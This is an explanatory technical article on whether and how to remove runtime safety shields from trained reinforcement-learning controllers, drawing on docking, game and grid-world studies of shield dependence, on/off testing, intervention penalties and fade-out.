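# Removing runtime action shields from learned controllers after training

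## What an action shield does and why operators consider removing it

An action shield is a layer between a learned controller and the machine it steers. It checks each action the controller proposes and blocks or replaces any it classifies as unsafe. Engineers have fitted shields to road vehicles, aircraft, spacecraft, robot arms and walking machines, under a confusing variety of names. When a controller learned by trial and error, they often added the shield at the start of training, because the controller's choices were still close to random. Once training ends, operators have to decide whether to keep the shield.

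The trial-and-error method is called reinforcement learning. At each step, a program observes the *state* of its surroundings, picks an *action* and receives a *reward*, a number that scores the result. Over many attempts, training adjusts the program's *policy*, the rule that maps what it observes to what it does, to increase the total reward. This policy is the controller. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) note in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even when training penalizes unsafe actions, a trained policy that always takes the action rated best may still take an unsafe one.

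### One control step, with a mask and with a post-shield

A docking spacecraft will serve as a running example. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained controllers to dock one simulated spacecraft with another. The state is six numbers, three for position relative to the target and three for velocity, and the action is a thruster force along each axis. The craft starts at rest, 100 to 150 metres from the target, and docks if it comes within 20 metres at under 0.2 m/s. Reaching that distance any faster counts as a crash. The reward is +1 for docking and −1 for crashing, plus a small amount for each metre the craft gets closer to the target.

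The shield enforces a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft approaches the target: *v* ≤ 0.2 + 2*nd*, where *d* is the distance in metres and *n* is 0.001027 per second, the rate at which the target circles the Earth. The limit is about 0.51 m/s at 150 metres and just over 0.40 m/s at 100 metres.

Suppose a 12 kg craft is 100 metres from the target and closing at 0.38 m/s, and the controller commands full thrust toward the target. If full thrust is one newton, one second of it adds about 0.08 m/s, which would take the craft to 0.46 m/s and over the limit.

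An action mask removes unsafe actions before the controller chooses. It needs a list of actions to work on. If the thruster has five settings (full or half thrust toward the target, none, and half or full thrust away), the shield calculates that they would produce speeds of 0.46, 0.42, 0.38, 0.34 and 0.30 m/s, respectively, one second later. The first two exceed the limit, so the mask removes them and the controller picks from the other three. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents software that produces this kind of mask as a row of true-or-false values, one per action. An action passes if its computed risk of ending in an unsafe state is no higher than a threshold the user sets. If no action passes, the software allows the least risky ones.

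A post-shield acts after the controller has chosen an action. Here the controller proposes full thrust, and the shield predicts that this would exceed the limit and substitutes another action, which counts as one intervention. The substitute depends on the design. A switching filter switches to a simple backup controller for that step, and the backup might brake. An optimisation filter picks the permitted action nearest to the proposed one, so here it might cut the thrust to about 0.3 newtons and let the craft gradually reach the limit. Real optimisation filters start reducing thrust earlier and keep the craft just short of the limit. Aerospace engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance: a monitor overrides an unverified controller, often by switching to a verified backup.

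A shield that looks only one second ahead may intervene too late. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer avoid the crash. A shield therefore has to keep the machine inside a *safe set*, the states from which some sequence of possible actions permanently avoids a violation. Designers either calculate that set in advance or have the shield simulate the backup controller from the current state at every step, to check whether it could still keep the machine safe.

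Many training set-ups mask actions that have no meaning in the current state, such as a move onto an occupied point in a board game or a command to close a docking latch that is already closed. These masks look just like shields in the code but do a different job. Removing one makes the controller waste steps on commands with no effect and do its task worse, whereas removing the speed-limit mask can let the craft collide with its target. Operators can distinguish the two kinds by working out what the machine would do if it carried out the forbidden action. This has to be based on how the real machine behaves, because a command that a simulator ignores might still jam a physical latch. From here on, "shield" means the kind of mask that prevents harm.

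### What the guarantee rests on

Engineers like shields because they come with proofs that, if certain conditions hold, the machine never leaves the safe set. The guarantee depends heavily on those conditions.

A shield can enforce its safety rule perfectly and still allow a crash if the rule is wrong. In the docking task as Hamilton and colleagues print it, the speed limit at 20 metres is 0.24 m/s, but the docking rule counts anything above 0.2 m/s inside 20 metres as a crash. A shield that enforced only the speed limit could therefore allow a slow crash unless the controller had learned to do the last bit of braking itself. The gap is small, and it can easily go unnoticed as long as the controller brakes enough.

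A shield that enforces a limit on total risk can still let a controller exceed that limit. Könighofer and colleagues describe a four-step task in which a risky action fails one time in ten and total risk may not exceed 10%. If the shield checks at each step only whether the rule could still be met from that point on, it will approve the risky action every time. A controller that takes the action at all four steps fails about 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) avoids this by setting a tolerance for each step in advance so that they add up to the total allowed. An operator who reads "5% threshold" on a shield's data sheet should check whether it limits risk over the whole task or only the risk from each step onward.

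The shield also depends on a model to predict what each action will do. If the machine behaves differently from the model, the safety proof no longer holds, as Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge of their own methods. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) lists the assumptions behind its docking shield: a target in a circular orbit, two rigid craft treated as points, a separation of no more than ten kilometres (beyond which the simplified equations of motion fail), and thrusters strong enough to brake in the worst position. A weakened thruster would therefore void the guarantee even if the code stayed the same.

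The remaining condition is accurate sensing. A shield acts on the state it receives and cannot detect on its own that the range finder is off by ten metres. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, for example, is a runtime assurance system that takes over from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Hobbs and colleagues explain that with a failed navigation unit, it might roll the aircraft inverted and pull it down. The requirements therefore forbid it to act when a subsystem it relies on has failed.

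Even when a shield's safety guarantee holds, it applies to the controller and shield together. Hobbs and colleagues define safety as a property of the closed loop, meaning the machine plus whatever ends up commanding it. Goodall and Belardinelli present it as an advantage that their proof assumes nothing about the learned policy and relies only on the backup controller and the rule for switching to it. The proof would hold even if the controller chose actions at random, so it provides no information about the controller on its own. A controller can perform much worse without its shield. In one of Hamilton and colleagues' set-ups, controllers docked in 92% of final trials with the shield on and 34% with it off. This is a case of shield dependence, where a controller needs its shield to behave safely or do its task.

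### Reasons to take it off

The simplest complaint about a shield is that it forbids too much. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone to fly among buildings, with wind that sometimes pushed it off course. Under a shield that tolerated no risk of collision, the drone learned to take a longer route and collected less reward. When the shield tolerated a 3% or 5% risk, the drone flew between the buildings. Both of these drones also learned faster and collected more reward than one with no shield, so in this experiment loosening the shield was a better remedy for over-restriction than removing it would have been.

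False interventions annoy people more than tight limits do, and people respond by turning the shield off. During the development of the F-16 system, a pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up", a sudden climb away from ground that was no threat, would probably make pilots turn the system off. The designers had asked pilots to dive at the ground and pull out when they became uncomfortable. Based on these dives, they counted a recovery as nuisance-free only if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. Bad interventions can also damage hardware. One of the four filters that Dunlap and colleagues compared switched rapidly between the main controller and the backup, which can wear out actuators.

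Those four filters also differed in computing time. The fastest was a switching filter with a safe set worked out in advance. Its optimisation counterpart took 3.25 times as long, and the two filters that simulated the backup controller at every step took 11.31 and 13.33 times as long. This hardly matters on a desktop computer, but it may on a flight computer with tight limits on power and weight. Goodall and Belardinelli's shield needs less computation roughly in proportion as it looks less far ahead, but a shield that allows the backup less time to return to safety may have to step in earlier and so over-restrict the controller.

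Shields also take work to build and maintain. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) reports that runtime assurance software is hard to write by hand and often hard to scale or port. Pranger and Könighofer found that building the model behind a shield can take considerable effort and expertise. Hobbs and colleagues add that a shield gives a system more parts that can fail and attackers more to target.

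The last reason to remove a shield is that a machine with one controller is easier to analyse than a machine that switches between two. This helps if the controller is small enough to verify exhaustively, but Hobbs and colleagues would not have fitted a shield to such a controller in the first place. It mostly does not help with a large neural network, which is hard to analyse even on its own. With the shield in place, engineers can verify the backup controller and the switching rule without analysing the network, and they need not repeat that work each time somebody retrains it. If they remove the shield, they have to reassess whether the system is safe after every update.

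### The case for leaving it on

A well-built shield does not change safe actions. Operators may want to remove it because the controller has become good, but if the controller now proposes only safe actions, the shield has no effect on the machine's behavior and no longer over-restricts it. If the shield still intervenes often, either the controller is still proposing unsafe actions or the shield misplaces the boundary between safe and unsafe actions, and a count of interventions alone cannot distinguish the two. Neither result is by itself a reason to remove the shield. The shield also requires computing, upkeep and extra parts, which is a real reason to remove it but seldom an urgent one.

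A shield's benefit comes from events too rare to show up in ordinary operation. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The jet's collision avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up. The system had been on those jets for less than two years, and someone reviewing almost any week in that period would have seen no benefit from it.

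The controller there was human, but roboticists take the same view of learned ones. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026), a paper about conversational systems, describes it as long-settled opinion in robotics that even high-performing controllers need an external safety layer, because surroundings are unpredictable, sensors are imperfect and small deviations add up. This is engineering custom, not an experimental result, but it still puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove the shield. That seems right, because the shield's guarantee reveals little about the controller.

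### Four things "removal" can mean

People say "remove the shield" for four quite different changes, which also differ in how easily an operator can reverse them.

*Loosening* keeps the shield active but relaxes its limits. An operator can raise the risk threshold or steepen the docking speed limit. The speed limit used by Dunlap and colleagues has twice the slope of the one used by Hamilton and colleagues and allows 0.61 m/s at 100 metres. F-16 pilots can similarly select a "min" setting, which shrinks the safety buffers for low flying but gives less protection. Loosening addresses over-restriction and many false interventions, while the shield still blocks the worst actions.

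*Logging without blocking* keeps the shield's calculations running but lets every proposed action through, so the craft immediately loses its protection. The operator gets a record of each time the shield would have stepped in and what happened when it did not. The computing load stays the same, so this option does not help an overloaded flight computer. The record also needs careful reading, because once the craft carries out an action the shield would have stopped, it is in a state the shielded craft would never have reached, and later entries depend on that state.

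*Disconnecting* also stops the shield's calculations. The shield remains installed, and someone can switch it back on, as F-16 pilots can with theirs. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch made pilots trust the system more. Disconnecting the shield frees the processor but also ends its record of unsafe actions, so the operator learns of them only from their consequences or from another monitor.

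*Physical removal* takes out the shield's code, wiring and any dedicated sensors or processors. Only this step eliminates the extra parts that can fail and the attack surface they add. It is also the hardest to undo, because the shield would have to be reinstalled and retested with a controller and a machine that may both have changed.

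## Testing whether the controller depends on its shield

For any form of removal, the first thing to find out is what the controller does when nothing corrects it. Records from shielded operation cannot show this. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) compared four controllers, trained in different ways, on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each won between 906 and 925 of 1,000 games with a shield on, but with the shield off the best won 870 and the worst 698. The shielded results alone would have given an operator little reason to prefer one controller to another.

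### Why a shielded controller may not learn to be safe

Many controllers learn by a *policy gradient* method. The controller gives every action a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing by the sum of these values over all the actions. After each choice, training adjusts the scores so that well-rewarded choices become more likely. The gradient is the list of these adjustments, one per action.

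*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions that each score 1.0, so each has a probability of 0.25. The controller picks the first and receives a reward of +1. The gradient for the chosen action's score is one minus its probability, and the gradient for every other score is minus that action's probability, which gives [0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25]. If a mask forbids the third action, it replaces that action's score with a large negative number. The action's probability falls to practically zero, and the other three rise to a third each. The same choice and reward then give [0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33].

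Because of that zero, the forbidden action's score stays the same while the others change. If training applies the nudges once at full size, the scores become 1.67, 0.67, 1.0 and 0.67, so the forbidden action now ranks second, although the controller has learned nothing about it. Removing the mask at this point would make the controller pick that action 23% of the time, compared with 17% if it had made the same update without a mask. In a real neural network, many states share weights, so a masked action's score does drift during training, but only as a side effect of what the controller learns elsewhere.

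Huang and Ontañón prove that the masked gradient is a correct gradient for the masked controller, so none of this is a fault in the training. Training improves the controller and mask as a pair. Removing the mask leaves a different controller, which the training did not optimise.

Masks and post-shields also limit what the controller experiences. In the docking task, a craft that trains under a working speed-limit shield is never going too fast at 60 metres out, so it never practises braking from there. Once the shield is off, a small error can carry it into states it never encountered in training. The type of shield affects how much experience is missing. Hamilton and colleagues point out that a switching filter intervenes only at the last moment, which leaves the controller free to explore, whereas an optimisation filter keeps steering it away from the boundary and so produces many near-identical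 samples.

A post-shield can also make the training record misleading. In the simplest shielded set-up that Hamilton and colleagues tried, the record pairs the action the controller *proposed* with the reward that followed the action the shield *substituted*. Suppose the craft is at 100 metres, closing at 0.38 m/s, and the controller proposes full thrust. The shield brakes instead, and the craft goes on to dock. The record now shows full thrust followed by a successful docking, and enough records like it will teach the controller to propose full thrust where it is dangerous.

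The obvious fix, storing the substituted action instead, worked badly with one of the two learning methods that Hamilton and colleagues tried. On a simpler task than docking, keeping a pendulum within one radian of upright for 200 steps, controllers trained this way lasted all 200 steps with the shield on but averaged about 65 with it off. In docking, they succeeded in at most 3% of trials even with the shield on. The researchers think that constant corrections near the boundary stopped these controllers from exploring. Even an accurate record of the shield's actions also leaves out what would have happened if the controller's proposed action had been carried out.

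### Taking a mask off

Huang and Ontañón tested the effect of removing a mask in µRTS, a simplified strategy game in which a worker gathers resources. The controller earns one point each time the worker harvests a resource and another when it brings the resource back to base, and a game lasts at most 200 steps. The mask hides squares that hold no unit the controller can command. It hides more squares on larger maps. A random choice of square finds a usable unit 12.5% of the time on the smallest map and about 0.3% on the largest.

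With the mask on, the controllers averaged 40 points on all four map sizes. With it off, the same controllers averaged 33.5 points on the 4×4 map, 25.9 on the 10×10, 17.3 on the 16×16 and 17.4 on the 24×24. Most of the loss came from wasted commands. On the 16×16 map, the controllers sent about 165 commands per game to squares with no usable unit.

Huang and Ontañón read this result fairly mildly, as evidence that the controllers "still produce useful behavior" without the mask. They say these controllers did much better than controllers trained with penalties for invalid commands instead of a mask. That is true on the three larger maps, where no penalised controller averaged more than one point. But on the 4×4 map, the best penalty setting scored 40, compared with 33.5 for the formerly masked controllers.

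The mild reading understates the risk of removing a safety shield. Each mistake in this experiment only wasted a step, so a controller could make 165 of them and still collect points, whereas a docking craft may not survive its first. The experiment also used only four random seeds per map, and the mask was incomplete, so the controllers had already had some practice at making invalid choices and seeing what followed. The experiment does show that a controller with a perfect score under a mask can get almost any score without it, and that the gap tends to widen as the mask rules out more choices.

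### Taking a runtime assurance filter off

Hamilton and colleagues ran the most thorough on/off comparison, training 880 controllers across 88 settings with ten random seeds each. The settings varied the task (the pendulum, docking in two dimensions or docking in three), the kind of shield (up to four per task), whether the controller trained with a shield, whether it received penalties, and the learning method. The two methods were proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from the choices of its current policy, and soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old experience and explores more. After training, they froze every controller and gave it 100 trials with the shield on and 100 with it off.

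The table gives the share of docking trials in which PPO controllers succeeded. The shield is a switching filter that simulates its backup controller at every step.

| How the controllers trained | 2D, shield on | 2D, shield off | 3D, shield on | 3D, shield off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield, no penalty | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| No shield, penalty for violations | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
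| Shield, no penalty | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Shield, penalty for interventions | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The drop from 0.92 to 0.34 in the third row is the example of shield dependence given earlier. In two dimensions, a small penalty for each intervention made the drop smaller, but success still fell from 0.73 with the shield to 0.46 without it. In three dimensions, the same penalty produced controllers that docked about as often without the shield (0.92) as with it (0.89). On the pendulum, PPO controllers succeeded every time with or without the shield, whether or not they were trained with the penalty. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a shield always risks dependence but only sometimes causes it.

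They also write that dependence can form only in controllers that trained with a shield. The first row of the table makes that doubtful. Those controllers trained without a shield, yet in two dimensions they docked 73% of the time with one and 27% without, so in practice they needed it too. Without a shield, controllers that had trained with one docked slightly more often (34%), so shielded training did not make the bare controller worse here. However, their 92% success rate with the shield hid how poorly they did without it. The second row suggests that the missing element was a penalty for violations, because controllers penalized for each violation learned to dock safely with no shield.

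A controller that relies on its shield for safety can also succeed almost as often without it. Another group of PPO controllers trained for two-dimensional docking with no penalty and with a switching filter whose safe set the designers had worked out in advance. They succeeded in 85% of trials with the shield on and 83% with it off, but with it off they violated the speed limits on about 155 of the 230 steps in an average trial. Presumably they approached fast and braked late, which works only if nothing delays the braking.

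The comparison can miss dependence when a controller is poor to begin with. The SAC controllers hardly ever docked, with or without a shield, so their success rate had almost no room to fall. When the shield was removed, one group's success rate fell from 2.6% to 0.9%, while its average reward per trial fell from 0.5 to −49. Hamilton and colleagues report that dependence was more common with PPO, but the SAC success rates for docking are too low to support that comparison.

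### Why dependence varies from seed to seed

Hamilton and colleagues found that within a single setting some controllers became dependent on the shield and others did not. They attributed the difference to the random seed, which fixes the network's starting weights and the randomness in its early choices. For example, two controllers could have the same code and settings but happen to try different approaches early in training. One tries a slow approach, seldom triggers the shield and learns to brake for itself. The other tries a fast approach and still gets the reward because the shield brakes for it each time, so training reinforces the fast approach.

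An average over seeds hides differences between controllers. A success rate of 0.34 could mean that three or four controllers in ten dock nearly every time and the rest nearly always fail, or that all ten dock about a third of the time. The reported standard deviation of 0.47 does not distinguish these cases, since any yes-or-no result with an average of 0.34 has that standard deviation. The spread in reward is a little more informative, because it was 0.39 with the shield on and 15.39 with it off, which shows that trials varied much more without the shield. An operator deploying one controller would make opposite decisions in the two cases, and only seed-by-seed results can tell them apart.

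### Penalties for blocked actions in Snake

Penalising the controller for each intervention helped in the docking task, but the Snake experiments give reason not to rely on it. Each player steers a snake through corridors, collects apples and tries not to collide. At every crossing, the shield calculates each corridor's risk of a collision in the next few moves and blocks corridors above a threshold. Könighofer and colleagues trained one controller with no shield, one with a plain shield that only blocked actions, and two with what they call informed shields, which also gave the controller −100 points for every blocked action. The strict informed shield blocked any action with a computed collision risk above 1%, while the permissive one used a 50% threshold.

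They then had each controller play 1,000 games with no shield and 1,000 with the strict one.

| Training | Wins, shield off | Wins, shield on |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Plain shield | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, strict | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, permissive | 741 | 925 |

The controller trained without a shield did best once all the shields were off. It had lost games by colliding and learned from the losses. The plain-shield controller couldn't learn this way because its shield had blocked the actions that led to collisions. The penalties closed less than half of the gap. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that this is because the controller received the −100 penalty for actions that *might* lead to a collision several moves later, which is harder to learn from than the collision itself.

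These controllers were deliberately reckless and could win by cutting off the other snake. With a more cautious style, the strict informed shield reduced collisions considerably, but unshielded training still gave better results. The gap between 870 and 698 is too wide to be chance in the games, but chance in training could explain part of it, since the results give one figure per method and no breakdown by seed. Even the controller trained without a shield won 43 more games with the shield than without it, and Könighofer and colleagues conclude that a controller needs its shield in deployment however it was trained.

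### What the 2026 studies add

The mask, docking and Snake results date from 2020 and 2022 and come from small networks and simple tasks. More recent work confirms that removing a mask is dangerous and finds more severe effects, but it also shows that training without one has drawbacks.

In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) trained controllers on Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, and on a dungeon task in which the player has to open doors along a corridor. Their strongest type of network scored 45.6 in Craftax with the mask on and −0.9 with it removed. On the dungeon task, where almost every method earned close to the maximum of 1.0, the same type of network fell to 0.3. Huang and Ontañón's controllers lost less, keeping between two fifths and five sixths of their score. The two studies used different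 masks and games, so this contrast doesn't establish a trend over time.

Zabounidis and colleagues also compared a network's internal activity in states where an action was allowed with its activity in states where it was not. After masked training, the correlation between the two was around 0.8 or higher. The network had hardly learned to tell such states apart, because the mask had always blocked the action when it was not allowed.

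It would be natural to conclude that controllers should train without masks from the start. The main finding of the same paper is that this can teach them to avoid actions they will later need. Picture a corridor with a staircase at the far end, where "descend" works only on the staircase. Early in training the controller wanders about the corridor, tries "descend", gets nothing for it, and training lowers the action's score. Because all states share the network's weights, the score also falls at the staircase, which the controller has not yet reached. Zabounidis and colleagues call this *valid action suppression*. They prove that, under two conditions, the probability of choosing the action at its first valid state is at most

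*e*^(−*K*) / *n*

where *n* is the number of actions and *K* adds up the suppression from every training step so far. The conditions are that the invalid action is always worse than some valid one in the states the controller visits, and that the network represents the visited and unvisited states in overlapping ways. The proof covers a simplified network with fixed internal features. With 43 actions the bound starts at about 0.023, and a *K* of 5.4 takes it down to roughly 0.0001.

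When controllers were trained in Craftax without a mask, their probability of descending while on a staircase fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames and stayed under 0.01 for more than 100 million. They eventually recovered and finished at 43.9, not far below the 45.6 reached with a mask, so in this game the lack of a mask mostly delayed learning. A developer with less training time available might stop before the recovery. In the docking task, the command to close the latch could be suppressed in the same way, because it is valid only on contact and a craft rarely makes contact early in training.

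Zabounidis and colleagues' remedy is to train with the mask while also teaching the network to predict which actions the mask allows, then to use those predictions as the mask afterwards. In Craftax, such a controller scored 43.2 with its own predictions and 48.8 with the true mask. They describe this as a 2% drop, measured against the unmasked controllers' 43.9, but the drop from the true mask is about 11%. An operator who did this with a safety shield would still be using a shield, but a learned one that is right 99% of the time instead of an exact one. That 99% means less than it appears to when most actions are invalid in most states, because a predictor could score well by rejecting nearly everything.

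In *Learning When to Act*, a study of runtime assurance, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained controllers that decide both what command to send and how long to hold it, for a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart and two simulated quadrotor drones. They report that the shield is essential because disabling it shortened the average time between commands by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84 on the three simpler machines. But the comparison appears to involve controllers that were trained without the shield. It is good evidence that a shield helps during training, but it doesn't show whether a controller trained with one can later do without it.

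The robustness tests by Haroon and colleagues are more relevant. The shield for the cart-pole controller stepped in on only 0.04% of decisions under normal conditions, but on 13.91% when they cut the simulated mass by 30% without giving the controller the new value. The controller for the more complex quadrotor triggered no interventions, even with the mass 30% higher or lower and with disturbances to its thrust. Haroon and colleagues call this a property of the conditions they tested, not a guarantee. Switching off a shield that never acts during a set of runs would leave those runs unchanged, so the absence of interventions is informative only if the test included conditions that should provoke them.

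### Running an on/off test

The basic test is to freeze the trained controller's weights so that it cannot keep learning, then run it in simulation from the same starting states with the shield on and with it off. The test is done in simulation because some unshielded runs will end badly. The simulator must carry out forbidden actions as the real machine would, rather than ignore them.

Each pair of runs should share everything except the shield, including the random disturbances, the sensor noise and the random numbers the controller uses to choose actions. In the unshielded run, the shield should log the actions it would have blocked but let them through. With a post-shield, the two runs will then be identical until the shield first intervenes, so any later difference follows from that intervention. With a mask, the runs can differ before the controller picks a forbidden action, because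 removing an action changes the probabilities of the rest even when the controller was unlikely to pick it. If the deployed controller will always take its top-scoring action, testing it that way avoids this problem.

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 docking pairs and the shield would have acted in 60 of them. The unshielded craft docks safely in 45 of those 60 and crashes in the other 15. Its overall crash rate is 1.5%, but its crash rate in the pairs where the shield would have acted is 25%. The 25% rate is the better guide to how much the controller relies on its shield. The overall rate depends heavily on how often the tester's starting states lead to trouble, and the other 940 pairs provide very little evidence about dependence.

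The choice of starting states therefore matters a great deal. Hamilton and colleagues' docking trials all began at rest, as far below the speed limit as a craft can be. A tester should add starts close to the boundary, such as 60 metres out at just under the limit of 0.32 m/s, or 30 metres out at just under 0.26. Some starts should be slightly over the limit, because an unshielded craft will eventually exceed it. The tester should exclude states from which no controller could recover. Hamilton and colleagues found that some earlier studies had made unshielded controllers cope with such states, or had given shielded ones an easier range of starts. When they corrected for inconsistencies of this kind, almost all the claimed advantages of the shielded methods disappeared. The cart-pole result is a reason to repeat the whole set with the machine's mass, thrust and sensor errors shifted from their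 nominal values.

For each run, the tester should record whether the craft docked, how many steps it spent in violation, and whether it failed to take a needed action, such as closing the latch. The last measure detects valid action suppression, which a count of forbidden actions would miss. Violations should be defined the same way with the shield on and off. In one of Hamilton and colleagues' three-dimensional settings, the shield made no interventions in 1,000 trials, yet the same controllers averaged about one violation per trial with it off. The shield cannot have been preventing those violations, so the two figures must have counted different things.

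Another useful check is whether the controller receives any information from the shield. One input to Haroon and colleagues' controllers is a flag that is 1 if the shield acted on the previous step. After the shield is disconnected, that flag might stay at 0 permanently, or it might vanish and leave the input undefined. The unshielded runs should reproduce whichever would happen on the real machine.

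A report should list the results for each seed separately, including the failures. The result for the seed that produced the controller awaiting deployment determines whether that controller's shield can be removed. The other seeds show how reliably the training method produces controllers that don't depend on their shields. If two seeds in ten produce dependent controllers, each retraining has perhaps a one-in-five chance of producing one, and the old test result does not apply to the new controller.

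Finally, the tester should set the pass mark before looking at the results and base it on performance in the unshielded runs, since a small difference between shielded and unshielded runs can mean that the controller does equally badly in both. The number of clean runs needed to support a given claim about risk has to be worked out statistically, and it is usually larger than people expect. If the controller fails, the operator can keep the shield or retrain the controller, for instance with *fade-out*, which applies the shield less and less often during training.

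## Training a controller to work without its shield

A controller that fails the on/off test might pass if trained differently. Several methods use a shield during training but aim for the controller to propose safe actions itself by the end. The simplest method adds one term to the reward, while the most elaborate ones change the learning problem.

### Penalties for interventions

The simplest method, already included in the docking and Snake experiments, is to subtract a penalty from the controller's reward each time the shield blocks or replaces an action. With a post-shield, this partly corrects the misleading training record, because an unsafe proposal now lowers the reward even when the shield's substitute leads to success.

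The method assumes that the penalty outweighs whatever reward the controller gains by relying on the shield. Suppose a fast approach triggers 20 interventions and, before penalties, earns 0.1 more reward than a slow one. A penalty of 0.001 per intervention subtracts only 0.02, so the fast approach still earns more. A penalty of 0.01 subtracts 0.2, so the slow approach earns more. A much larger penalty could teach the craft to stay far from the target, where the shield never acts. Hamilton and colleagues' penalty removed shield dependence in three-dimensional docking but only reduced it in two dimensions, so the right size evidently varies even between similar tasks. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) add in *CBF-RL* that penalties leave the controller to find safer actions on its own, which slows training.

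Some developers scale the penalty to the size of the correction, so that a slightly unsafe proposal is penalised less than a very unsafe one. This gives the controller more to learn from, but it can leave its proposals unsafe. Suppose the best thrust for the task is one newton and the shield permits at most 0.3. Training minimises ½(*u* − 1)² + ½λ(*u* − 0.3)², where *u* is the proposed thrust and λ is the weight on safety. The minimum is at *u* = (1 + 0.3λ)/(1 + λ), which is 0.65 newtons for λ = 1, 0.36 for λ = 10 and 0.307 for λ = 100, and stays above 0.3 for any finite λ. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, prove that this problem applies to squared-distance penalties in general. If the best safe action lies on the boundary and the task loss would still fall beyond it, no finite weight makes training settle on that action. The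 remaining violation shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/λ.

Nobody would notice the excess with the shield on, because the shield would trim 0.36 to 0.3 at every step, but without it the craft would always be slightly over the limit. A larger λ reduces the excess but requires smaller training steps, and when Cao and Borrelli reduced the step size accordingly in a car-racing task, the controller never properly learned to drive. An easier remedy is to train against a stricter limit than the real one. In one of their test problems, the true limit on the state was 15 and the training limit was 14, so exceeding the training limit slightly did no harm.

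The penalty is also part of the training signal, so anyone who can corrupt that signal can corrupt the penalty.

### Fade-out

Fade-out withdraws the shield gradually while the controller is still learning. The shield checks each action with probability *p*, which falls gradually from one to zero. If an unsafe action goes unchecked, it is carried out, and the controller receives the resulting reward or penalty.

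Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, tested fade-out on six grid tasks in which the controller observes only part of the state. In one, a robot must cross a maze of hidden traps when its exact starting position and the distance each move covers are uncertain. It earns 1,000 points at the exit and loses 1,000 in a trap. In others, the robot must avoid patrols or cross the grid before its fuel runs out. The shield keeps a list of every position the robot could be in and permits an action only if a safe route to the goal will remain whatever happens. This requires a model of which moves are possible, but not how likely they are.

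The controllers trained for 5,000 episodes, each a single attempt at the task. They learned with REINFORCE, an early and simple policy gradient method. In two of the four set-ups, the shield stayed fully on for the first 1,000 episodes, then the researchers either switched it off at once or faded it out. The table gives the number of safety violations, averaged over the six tasks.

| Set-up | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
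|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield kept on | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden switch-off | 1,867 | 502 |
| Fade-out | 27 | 5 |

The paper's caption labels these figures "per episode", but they must be totals, because according to the same caption a controller can commit at most one violation in an episode. Without a shield, about 63% of training episodes ended in a violation. The rates after learning are harder to work out, because Carr and colleagues do not define where "after" begins or how many episodes it covers. It must cover at least 1,023, since the unshielded controllers committed that many violations. If it covers between 1,023 and 5,000, the five violations under fade-out amount to roughly one in 200 to one in 1,000 episodes. The five violations are an average over six tasks, so all 30 could have come from one task, whose rate would then be between 0.6% and 3%.

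Fade-out did far better than sudden switch-off, even though the controllers that lost their shield suddenly kept learning without it. Those controllers had no violations in the first 1,000 episodes, but they violated the rules in at least 47% of the remaining training episodes and continued to do so after training. Fade-out still left some violations, and a docking craft that crashed once in 200 or once in 1,000 attempts would be unacceptable to most operators. The controllers that kept their shield had no violations. The paper's abstract describes controllers as remaining safe after the shield is removed, which overstates these results, but the main text says that fade-out "cannot prevent safety violations completely".

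Carr and colleagues recommend removing a shield only when it is too conservative and entering some of the forbidden states would be "unfortunate but not safety-critical". In the fuel task in their appendix, the shield sends the rover back to recharge whenever it might otherwise run out of fuel. With only a dozen or so steps, the shielded rover never reaches the goal, while an unshielded rover takes the chance and often gets there. The shield is too conservative here because stranding a simulated rover does no harm, whereas the speed limit on a docking craft is safety-critical.

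Controllers that never had a shield did worst in these tasks, whereas in Snake, training without a shield produced the best unshielded player. This is probably because rewards are rare in these tasks. In the trap maze, a robot moving at random crashes after about 12 steps without a shield, but with one it survives and reaches the exit after about 47. In one of the patrol tasks, the unshielded controller learned to stay in a corner, scoring about −100 when 991 was possible. A shield early in training lets the controller experience success. This benefit is smaller where an unshielded learner succeeds often enough anyway, as in Snake.

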